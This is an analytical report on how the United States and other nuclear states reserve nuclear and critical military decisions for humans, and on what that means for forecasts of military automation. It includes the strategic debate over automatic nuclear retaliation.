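# Human control of nuclear and other critical military functions, and its effect on forecasts of military automation

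## What is reserved for humans, and what "automated" means

Human control of critical military functions means reserving certain tasks for people even where a machine could do them. The best-known case is the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the United States only the president can order their use, and all five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have affirmed, in differing words, that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons. A reserved function is a military task that policy or law keeps for a person.

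Armed forces are automating quickly. A forecaster who extends the trend in uncrewed vehicles will eventually project a force with no crews. If governments permanently keep crews in part of the force, the trend has to flatten before that point. But not every function reserved for humans requires a crewed vehicle. "Human control" can mean that a person authorises an action or that a person sits in the vehicle that carries it out, and many weapons have only one of these.

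### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary draws on US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. Lethal autonomous weapons have no internationally agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject. The directive classifies weapons mainly by what the operator does when they select and engage targets, regardless of whether anyone is aboard.

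A weapon has a human in the loop when it cannot attack until a person selects or authorises the target. The MQ-9 Reaper drone, for example, flies with nobody aboard, but a crew at a ground station picks the target and releases the missile.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on many warships is a common example. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, its radar finds an incoming missile, tracks it and opens fire, since the missile could arrive before a sailor had worked through the same steps. The 2012 text of the Department of Defense directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and platforms against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, but did not allow them to select human beings as targets.

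"Out of the loop" means that once someone has activated the weapon, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) treats this as equivalent to "full autonomy". One example is Israel's Harpy, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead. After launch, it circles over an area, searches for emissions from air-defence radars and dives onto a radar that it detects.

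The number of people aboard a ship or aircraft doesn't show how much control humans have over its weapons. A destroyer may have hundreds of people aboard, but its Phalanx gun can fire without any of them choosing the target. A Reaper drone fires only when someone on the ground decides it should, even though nobody is aboard.

The United States does not require a human in the loop for every weapon. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite this nonexistent requirement. The American promise to keep a human in the loop concerns nuclear weapons and comes from other documents.

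### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, links, procedures and people that warn of an attack and carry a launch order. The American version was built piecemeal over decades, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on NC3 repeats an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the standard for all of it as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always be usable when the president orders it, and must never go off by accident or without that order. These goals conflict, because a lock that blocks an unauthorised launch can also fail when the order is real.

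The designers chiefly had in mind a surprise missile attack on the United States. Satellites give the first warning, using infrared sensors that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear mission, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then track the missiles in flight. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, puts the first radar detection of an intercontinental missile at roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch location. The assessment process uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar, so that a fault in one type of sensor cannot by itself create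 a convincing false alarm, but a president under time pressure could still decide before the radars had reported.

Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then assess whether an attack is under way and tell their commanders how confident they are. Robert Kehler, a retired general who used to head Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers next bring in advisers to confirm what is happening, then more senior people, and finally the president if the situation calls for it. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably skip most of these steps and call the president immediately.

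The president then hears advice from the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command, who can describe the attack and explain the options. Planners have worked out many of these options in advance, and a military aide who is always near the president carries them in a briefcase called the "football". None of these advisers has a veto. The Congressional Research Service states in its brief on launch authority that the president needs no agreement from military leaders or Congress, although officers have a duty to follow only legal orders and might press for changes to an order whose legality they doubted.

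A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half as long. Some analysts estimate that detection, conferences and transmission would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. That estimate assumes the president wants to launch before the attack lands. The president could also wait, because bombers can leave their bases early and submarines may well survive. The president can also start the launch process with no attack under way, since the United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first.

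To give an order, the president proves his identity with codes from a card he carries, called the "biscuit". The Pentagon command centre then produces an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and sends it over several radio and satellite routes at once. One route runs through E-6B aircraft, which trail long wire antennas to reach submerged submarines.

Crews carry out the last step, and *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the safeguards that apply to it. Crews check the message against sealed authenticators they already hold, which contain time-sensitive codes. Under the two-person rule, two authorised operators must each confirm the order and act on it. Split knowledge means that no one person has enough information to complete the critical steps alone, and missile crews in their launch centres also use dual-key systems. Most American weapons also have an electronic lock,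 called a permissive action link, that keeps the weapon from arming until it receives the right code.

| Step | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Detect launches, filter out clutter, track missiles | Monitor the results |
| Assessment | Combine data from different sensors | Judge how likely an attack is and convene the conferences |
| Advice | Store and help to update prepared plans | Explain the options to the president |
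| Order | Encrypt and transmit the message | The president decides and proves his identity; officers issue the order |
| Crew action | Block arming without a valid code; guide the missile after launch | Two people verify the order and carry it out |

### How much of the chain is already automatic

Software has for decades processed much of the information the president receives about possible attacks, and nobody proposes going back to raw radar returns. Hays traces the practice to SAGE, an air-defence network from the 1950s whose computers processed radar data and guided interceptions. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of large radars from the same period, used automatic signal processing to find possible missiles among cluttered returns, which was too hard for unaided operators. By the 1970s satellites were automatically recognising the infrared signature of a missile plume.

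Officers now want to add artificial intelligence to nuclear command and control. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) covers a panel discussion in which Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command suggested that AI should choose the fastest and safest route for a message from the president to the forces, because a human operator could not tell which of a hundred routes an enemy had compromised. A Space Force colonel wanted to use AI to predict maintenance needs. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, had earlier said he would like to use it in planning, to bring a president new options within minutes instead of the couple of hours he might now need.

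All of them insisted on a human in the loop, but not all meant the same role. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara meant the president, who decides whether to use the weapon. Neuman was talking at one point about a person who makes sure that the transmitted data are correct. A government could remove the person Neuman described, keep the one Gebara described, and still truthfully say that a person makes the decision. The phrase "human in the loop" therefore always needs to specify which step the human is involved in.

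### Authority, presence and process

Three separate things can be reserved for people, and a rule about one of them settles nothing about the others.

Authority is about who decides. The president's sole power to order nuclear use is a reservation of authority, whether he gives the order from a bunker, an aircraft or a car. Presence is about where people have to be, either aboard the vehicle or at the console that controls it. Process is about how people have to act, and includes the two-person rule, split knowledge, physical keys and codes.

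The Minuteman III, the American land-based intercontinental missile, flies with nobody aboard, so it would be classed as completely uncrewed in any count of vehicles. Yet its launch is under strict human control. It cannot leave the silo until the president has ordered a strike (authority) and a crew in a launch centre (presence, but at a console) has verified the order and acted on it together (process). All of this control comes before the flight, and no one can disable the missile once it has left the silo.

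Some past US arrangements left decisions to use nuclear weapons to humans without ensuring that the president made them. From the 1960s until 1992, Knight-Boyle reports, the commander of NORAD had advance authority to use low-yield nuclear weapons in defence of American or Canadian territory, under severe restrictions and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Under this arrangement, called pre-delegation, a person still made the decision, but it no longer had to be the president. Until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device to the submarine force, crews were technically able to launch missiles after losing contact with national leaders, so the hardware did not fully enforce the president's sole authority. Both arrangements kept a human in the loop, which suggests that the phrase alone guarantees little about who makes the decision.

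The two-person rule guards against a crew member who is confused, disloyal or wrong, but it does not apply to the president, who decides alone.

### What a forecast of automation counts

A forecast of military automation can count platforms, people, missions or decisions, and the results can differ widely. Suppose an air force has 100 strike aircraft, each with a crew of two, and replaces 60 of them with drones, each flown by a two-person crew on the ground. The drones stay up longer and fly 75 of every 100 missions. The force still needs 200 crew members, and a person still approves every strike.

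This force is now 60% uncrewed by number of platforms and 75% uncrewed by number of missions. It still needs 200 aircrew, the same as before, with 80 in the air and 120 on the ground. None of its decisions to strike is automated. Two people could therefore read the same table correctly and describe the force as "mostly automated" or "not automated at all", depending on which measure they use.

For a forecast of platforms, then, the reservation that matters is a rule requiring human presence in the vehicle. Reserving authority for humans need not keep any platform crewed. An uncrewed bomber could in principle wait for a coded presidential order just as a missile does, and the president would have as much authority over it as over a B-52. A government may have good reasons to refuse such an aircraft, but only a rule about crews, or a settled habit of buying crewed bombers, would exclude it.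 Determining how much of any real force such rules cover requires counts of forces.

Even the aircraft used for nuclear command may not stay crewed. Hays mentions concepts for replacing today's large airborne command posts with a more dispersed arrangement, which could include smaller crewed aircraft, uncrewed ones or greater reliance on satellites. The choice would have to be made separately for each job, because an aircraft such as the E-6B does more than one. It relays orders to submarines, and its crew can also launch Minuteman missiles if the ground centres are out of action. The Navy's planned successor, the E-130J, will take over only the relay work, and as of 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, a study was still under way on what to do about the airborne command post. An uncrewed aircraft could plausibly relay orders, but launching missiles is harder to hand over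 because present procedure requires two people to act, and they would have to do so from somewhere else.

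## What governments have committed to, and the reasons they give

Seven nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. These governments reserve authority for people, and some also reserve parts of the process, but none of the statements collected in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* requires a crew aboard any aircraft, ship or vehicle. Whether the new American bomber, the B-21, flies with a crew is therefore a separate decision.

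Official texts are good evidence of what a government intends, or at least of what it wants others to believe it intends, but much weaker evidence of what its forces do. The exact words still matter, because some of these promises cover far more of the chain from warning to launch than others.

### Seven states, several promises

The table gives a recent or especially specific text from each government. The last column is an interpretation, and the governments may read their own words differently.

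| State | Text | Key wording | Steps it seems to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Warning through to crew action |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "Human political control" at all times | Who is in charge; a joint paper of August 2022 adds informing and executing |
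| France | Joint paper with the United States and Britain, August 2022 | Human control of actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions | Warning through to crew action |
| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Russia | Report to the treaty conference, 2026 | Human judgement plays a "decisive role" | Unclear |
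| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | Nuclear decisions "remain under human control" | Decisions, of a kind left unspecified |
| Pakistan | Comment on a UN resolution on military AI | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use the weapons | The decision |

Israel and North Korea, the other two states with nuclear weapons, do not appear in the collection. The Russian wording comes from an unofficial machine translation, so individual words may not be reliable. Pakistan's own comment covers only the decision, but Pakistan also endorsed a wider formula at a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, as did the United States, Britain and France.

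### What "informing and executing" adds

When President Biden and President Xi met in November 2024, they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also discussed the need to consider the risks of military AI more carefully. Getting the two leaders to state a nuclear principle together was an achievement, but the principle covers only the decision itself. It does not cover what information the person deciding receives beforehand or how the order is transmitted afterwards.

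Britain, France and the United States had gone further in 2022. In their joint paper for that year's treaty conference, they promised human control and involvement in every action critical to informing or executing a decision on nuclear use. "Informing" covers warning, assessment and advice, while "executing" covers transmitting the order and the work of the crews.

Suppose software merges satellite and radar data and shows the president a single line, "Attack under way, 99% confidence." No officer has examined the data. The president has six minutes, decides alone and orders retaliation. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi wording because a human made the decision, but it would probably breach the 2022 joint paper because no person controlled the step that informed him.

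The wider promise also has a weak point in the word "critical". Software already filters the sensor data behind a president's warning. If that filtering counts as critical, the three governments were arguably breaking their promise when they made it. They presumably mean something narrower, such as the judgement that an attack is real. General Neuman's idea of letting AI choose the route for a launch message is similarly hard to classify. A bad choice could stop the order from arriving, which sounds critical, but an official could just as easily call it routine network management. The Arms Control Association notes that states have no agreed definitions, and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

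The American texts also differ from one another. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 committed to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Ending matters too, because a system that kept launching after the president ordered a halt would have taken the decision away from him. The Trump administration's report of May 2026 promises a human in the loop "in all cases", but it drops the reference to "all actions critical to" informing and executing. A lawyer could argue that this requires only one person at each stage, rather than one in every critical action. The Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation of the same policy, which is the more natural reading.

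Congress used a third formula in section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises defence spending. Under this section, it is American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. "Positive" means that someone must act before a weapon can be launched. A system that launched missiles unless an officer pressed a stop button would have a human on the loop but would fail this test. The principle applies to carrying out a decision, not to the warning that comes before it. "Should not" also reads as a statement of policy rather than a prohibition.

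### The reasons governments give

The texts give few reasons, and the most common is responsibility. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia described the human decision-maker as the one who bears responsibility for a decision to use force. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called for human beings to take "ultimate responsibility" and said that human control of weapons should "prevent unauthorized actions". Britain's phrase about political control suggests a related concern, that elected leaders should keep the choice. President Trump gave a similar reason for military AI in general in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), where he attributed public trust in the armed forces to an unbroken chain of command and accountability. The memorandum defines that chain as a succession of individuals.

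If a government reserves the launch decision for a person because it wants someone to answer for it, that reason will still apply as machines improve. Making fewer errors than any general would not make a machine responsible for the decision.

But responsibility cannot explain why nuclear weapons get a stricter rule than other weapons. The Pentagon is willing to field weapons that choose their own targets, and it still holds the commanders who deploy them responsible. It could likewise hold a president who switched on an automatic launch system responsible for what the system did. Nuclear weapons presumably get a stricter rule because a mistake would be so large and irreversible, and because political leaders want to keep this choice for themselves. Evidence about how well people and machines perform could weaken the fear of mistakes over time, but the leaders' wish to keep the choice would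 be harder to change.

Governments that agree on the principle of human control still disagree on how to word it. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control", while Russia opposes including that phrase or others such as "context-appropriate human control and judgement" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them clearly. The objection is fair, but rejecting these phrases also leaves Russia free to judge its own compliance against a looser standard. For example, a promise that human judgement plays a "decisive role" might be consistent with Perimeter, the Soviet-built system for ensuring retaliation if the leadership had been killed.

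### A looser rule for conventional weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires less human control than the nuclear commitment does. Weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service cited by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, this doesn't require anyone to control the weapon by hand. A person can study the area, decide to deploy the weapon and then leave it to operate autonomously.

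The main safeguard is a review by senior officials, which an autonomous weapon normally has to pass twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before the weapon is used in operations, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for an "urgent military need".

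Congress has so far chosen to monitor the waivers rather than restrict them. Under section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of granting one. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the system concerned and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the section does not require a new notice if a waiver runs past its expected end. A temporary exception could therefore last for years without the committees hearing about it again.

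The scope clause in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* opens by covering autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems across the whole department, without singling out nuclear ones. Any later exemption for nuclear weapons would have a limited effect, because the directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a weaker standard than a human in the loop. The stricter nuclear rule comes from the posture review, the report to the treaty conference and section 1638.

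### The policy update that was due in September

The rule for conventional weapons may soon change. On 5 June 2026, in NSPM-11, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

The deadline fell in early September. No new version of the directive appears to have come out by early December, and the Department of Defense's January 2023 text is still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without releasing it. The defence committees of Congress should know which, because a fiscal 2024 law entitles them, but not the public, to a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive.

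The memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, so it neither repeats nor withdraws the nuclear promise. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon with a human only on the loop could meet that definition.

Other decisions in 2026 point the same way. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that, as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* in Arms Control Today, the Pentagon also decided to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, an American AI company, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous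 weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated in February and March.

This dispute matters for reserved functions because a supplier's contract can forbid a use that the law permits, as some contracts did for a time. Once suppliers must accept any lawful use, the only remaining limits are those in statutes, directives and presidential policy. It then matters much more whether a law forbids AI from doing something or a policy says only that it "should not".

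NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that congressional Democrats were worried, partly because of the Pentagon's use of AI in operations in Venezuela and Iran, that the administration wanted to weaken safety procedures and human input. They may be right, but an update could also tighten the directive, which includes little about how to test modern AI. NSPM-11 separately orders new methods for testing AI used in national security.

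### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The administration is also reorganising how it would buy and supply these weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to provide drones and robots to all the services. The United States has 11 combatant commands and last created one in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

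The Autonomous Warfare Command is so far mostly a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets the timetable. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, and the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would permit one. If Congress does not act, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. Some version of the command is therefore likely even if the legislation stalls.

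The stated mission is to build cheap uncrewed forces quickly and in large numbers, and it does not cover nuclear launch. It would make the uncrewed share of the conventional force grow faster without changing the commitment to human control of nuclear weapons.

Under the Senate plan, the head of the new command would be the main authority for operational testing of robotic and autonomous systems, according to the bill summary on the tracking website PolicyRisk (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). This deserves some suspicion because an officer whose job is to field drones quickly would also oversee the tests of whether they work.

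A military can add uncrewed systems without reducing its personnel. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the same bill includes over $1 billion in extra authorised funding for uncrewed vessels and an increase of 40,100 in active-duty personnel, or about 3%, across the five services it lists. The Pentagon's memo gave the Autonomous Warfare Command's planners until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics. Crews may move from the vehicles to other jobs, as with the drone crews on the ground in the earlier example.

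### Missile defence and other reserved functions

American law reserves some missile defence decisions for people, as it does nuclear launch. Section 1654 of the fiscal 2026 defence act bars the Pentagon from buying missile interceptions as a subscription or pay-per-use service. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) quotes the section as treating targeting, launch authorisation and engagement as an "inherently governmental function". Only federal employees or members of the armed forces may make those decisions.

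Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, reads this as a rule against contractors, although it looks at first like a rule against automatic missile defence. Companies competing for work on Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile shield, had proposed to own the system and license its use to the government. Critics feared that the owner could restrict the shield or switch it off.

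Toh's reading is the more plausible one. If section 1654 required an official to approve every shot, it would conflict with automatic defences such as the Phalanx gun. A more workable interpretation is that an official decides when to switch the defences on and under what conditions they may fire. The law would then determine whose employee holds that authority, but software could still control when they fire. Counting section 1654 as a limit on automation would probably be a mistake.

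The Senate committee applies a similar idea to cyber operations. Its bill would start a trial in which contractors run limited operations to gain access to networks, under Cyber Command's authority and the direct oversight of cleared government staff. Here too, the requirement concerns who supervises the work and places no obvious limit on how much of it software does.

Congress can also set rules on the make-up of a fleet. PolicyRisk's summary includes a requirement for the Air Force to keep at least 180 uncrewed MQ-9 drones from October 2028. A similar minimum for crewed bombers would cap automation, but none of the nuclear commitments in the table includes one.

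### The proposed ban on AI launch decisions

As of early December 2026, US policy bars AI from carrying out a nuclear launch without human action. A legal ban on AI deciding a launch is part of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, which is not yet law. PolicyRisk describes the bill as banning certain uses of AI in weapons, "such as using AI to decide a nuclear launch". The Senate committee's summary confirms that the bill would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law, with standards for human judgement and a list of "prohibited uses", but it does not name those uses.

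The Senate committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 on 12 June, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The House passed a different version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House committee's draft is more general on autonomous weapons. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would require the Pentagon to update its policy within a year and to identify the human commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force.

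Negotiators from the two chambers must agree on one text, and they were still working on it in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. They could keep the Senate's ban, narrow it or drop it. The bill is more likely to fail over issues that have little to do with AI. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) lists the disagreement over total defence spending as the main obstacle, followed by possible renewed military action against Iran. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before it ends in January, the ban will lapse too, and supporters will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats will control.

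If passed, the ban might change very little in the short run, since no American official quoted on the subject wants AI to make the launch decision. It would matter more later, because a president can drop a sentence from a posture review without anyone's approval but would need Congress to repeal a prohibition. The ban would also exclude AI launch decisions from the "any lawful use" that suppliers must accept. As summarised, though, it covers only the decision itself. An AI could still legally assess the attack and recommend the response as long as a person gave the order, so the proposed law is narrower than the promise three governments made in 2022.

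### Compliance, secrecy and later governments

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six principles for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use, although the principles call for monitoring. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its 10 authorized posts.

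The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps towards the principles. The memo was also non-binding guidance. Nuclear command has much stricter procedures and a long history of enforcing them, so it would be wrong to apply these figures to it. The figures do show that five years after a principle is published, the people building the systems can still be unsure how it applies to them.

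In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. The committee's tasks include proposing safeguards that "maintain appropriate human decision-making". Basumallik and colleagues found that, as of the end of June, no public material showed whether the committee existed. The Pentagon did not have to announce it, so may have formed one without saying so publicly.

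Governments have an even harder time checking one another. A satellite can photograph missile silos and bombers, but it cannot show whether software or an officer judged a warning to be real. The difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop may be just a setting, as when a crew switches a Phalanx gun to automatic. Inspectors would need access to computers and procedures that nuclear states guard more closely than almost anything else. None of the seven states has offered such access in these commitments, so each has to rely on what the others say.

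Some of the relevant policy is also secret. Trump ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, and the Pentagon may attach classified annexes to its notices of waivers. The NSPM-11 annex could well contain nuclear rules stricter than the public ones, or exceptions to them. Inferring secret rules from public principles is risky. In the past, nobody could have worked out the NORAD commander's pre-delegated authority from the principle that the president decides.

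A later government may not keep the promise, but the nuclear rule has a better record than AI policy in general. Biden's administration stated the rule in 2022, Congress endorsed a version of it in the fiscal 2025 act, and Trump's administration repeated it in May 2026. The following month, Trump revoked National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's wider 2024 policy on AI in national security. Trump kept the nuclear rule even though he was willing to discard Biden's wider policy, which is evidence that the two parties agree on the rule.

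This evidence still comes from a single change of administration, and forecasts of military automation often run for decades. If each four-year presidential term carried a 5% chance that the government would abandon the rule, the rule would have about a 74% chance (0.95^6) of surviving six terms, or 24 years. If the chance of abandonment were 15% per term, the chance of survival would fall to about 38%. Nobody knows the true figure, and the commitments provide no way to estimate it.

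## Strategic arguments for and against automatic launch

A government is more likely to keep its promise of human control if it gives up little by doing so. It gives up nothing if it can retaliate just as surely with a person in charge, but it might give up its deterrent if its leaders expect to die before they can give an order. Strategists have argued about this since the Cold War, usually starting from the always/never standard.

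### The always/never problem

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the US National Security Council, calls measures that serve the "always" half of the standard "positive controls" and those that serve the "never" half "negative controls."

Adding a second key-holder shows how ensuring that genuine orders are carried out conflicts with preventing false ones from being obeyed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a crew member fails to carry out a genuine order 2% of the time and obeys a false one once in 1,000 times. If two people must both act, false orders succeed once in a million times, but genuine orders succeed 96% of the time instead of 98%. If either person can launch alone, genuine orders succeed 99.96% of the time, but false ones succeed about once in 500 times. These calculations assume that the two people make mistakes independently,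 but a forged order good enough to fool one of them would probably fool the other.

According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), Soviet designers also studied how the number of people involved in a decision affected the system's reliability. They wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

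Automatic launch strongly favours "always" because it removes the risk that the person with authority is dead, out of reach or unwilling to act. But it also removes the last person who could notice that something is wrong.

### The case for keeping a person in the decision

The first argument for human control is that nobody can recall a missile after launch, whereas a state that holds fire can still launch later as long as some of its weapons survive. This favours waiting unless a first strike would destroy the state's whole arsenal, in which case holding fire is irreversible too. However, irreversibility is a better argument for delay than for human control, because a computer could also be programmed to wait.

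The argument is also stronger for the first use of nuclear weapons than for later uses. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on Russian nuclear arms control, told ChinaTalk that a human must make the initial decision. He expects leaders to delegate many decisions once nuclear weapons have been launched, possibly to AI and possibly including some decisions about further nuclear use.

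A second reason is that a machine that learns needs examples, and there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states to learn from. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) concede this in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, although they propose automated retaliation for the United States. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, which isn't possible with nuclear war. In a reply to their article, *Whither Skynet?*, O’Brien (2019) adds that Go players can always see where the pieces are. In a crisis, an enemy would feed false data to the sensors and might then start destroying them.

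Data is scarce for training software to judge an attack and choose a response, but much less so for training it to detect missiles. Lowther and McGiffin returned to the subject about five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, which points out that existing warning systems collect plenty of data for training software on narrow tasks, such as recognising a missile's infrared signature. Presidents also lack experience in judging an attack and choosing a response, since they don't take part in the regular nuclear command exercises.

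People have knowledge from outside the warning system. In 1979, a training tape loaded by mistake caused a false alarm in an American nuclear command computer. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains the same data a real attack would produce.

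A third argument against automatic launch is accountability, the reason governments give most often. O'Brien supports it with a 1970s IBM training document that ruled out management decisions by computers for the same reason. Vaddi's version is more specific to nuclear weapons. He considers their use an inherently political decision that depends on the president's own sense of how people at home and abroad will react. If it were only a matter of calculation, he says, the government could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago.

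Lowther and McGiffin's later proposal is a good answer to the objection about accountability. A newly elected president would go through a set of attack scenarios with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each, which the system would store. The president would still be answerable for these choices and would have had more time to think about them. Accountability therefore requires a person to decide, but that person can do so before an attack begins.

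This plan is weakest in how it matches an attack to a scenario. Suppose the president has chosen one response to 20 missiles aimed at silos and another to 200 aimed at cities, but the actual attack consists of 60 missiles, half of them with unclear targets. In automatic mode, software would decide which scenario was closest and authorise the response. Lowther and McGiffin say their design avoids giving AI the authority to decide, but in this case software would make the most important decision.

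Finally, a person can hesitate, ask for another radar reading or call the other side's leader. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders could choose not to respond to a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have assumed it was an accident. Programmers could write the same exception into an automatic system, but only for accidents they had thought of.

This argument assumes that there is some time to decide. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects the dangers of much faster decisions, or of less human involvement in launches, to outweigh the benefits. He is probably right, but a president with six minutes to decide will not reconsider much either. Weapons and plans that allow a slow decision matter at least as much as having a person involved.

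### The case for automatic retaliation

Lowther and McGiffin want a system that would detect an attack, choose among responses approved beforehand and direct the forces. Their main reason is that warning time is shrinking. Missiles already arrive far sooner than Soviet bombers would have, and a RAND engineer they quote thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. If detecting the attack, deciding and sending the order take longer than the flight, the president still has formal authority over the response but cannot use it in time.

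O'Brien disputes most of their examples. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile but slower over a long route, so leaders would have more time. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could hit coastal cities but not Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. He accepts that cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast threaten Washington, but says they have done so for decades.

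He is convincing about the glider and the torpedo, but an old threat can still be unsolved. The larger problem for Lowther and McGiffin is that stealthy cruise missiles are an odd reason to build software that reacts to warnings, since faster decisions don't help against a missile that no sensor has detected. A system that waited for nuclear explosions before acting might help.

Such a system would also address the fear of decapitation, a strike that kills the leaders before they can respond. An attacker might risk a first strike if killing a few dozen people would prevent retaliation. David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the Soviet programme, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to station Pershing II missiles in Europe. The United States once accepted similar reasoning on a small scale. Lowther and McGiffin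 describe a device on early B-52 bombers that would set off the bombs if enemy defences had incapacitated the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude.

Automatic retaliation could make leaders more patient. If they know that a response will follow their deaths, they have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. This is probably the best argument for automation, because it gives people more time to decide. It works only if the machine does not launch until the leaders are dead. The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose would lose this advantage, because it would respond to incoming weapons while the president was still alive.

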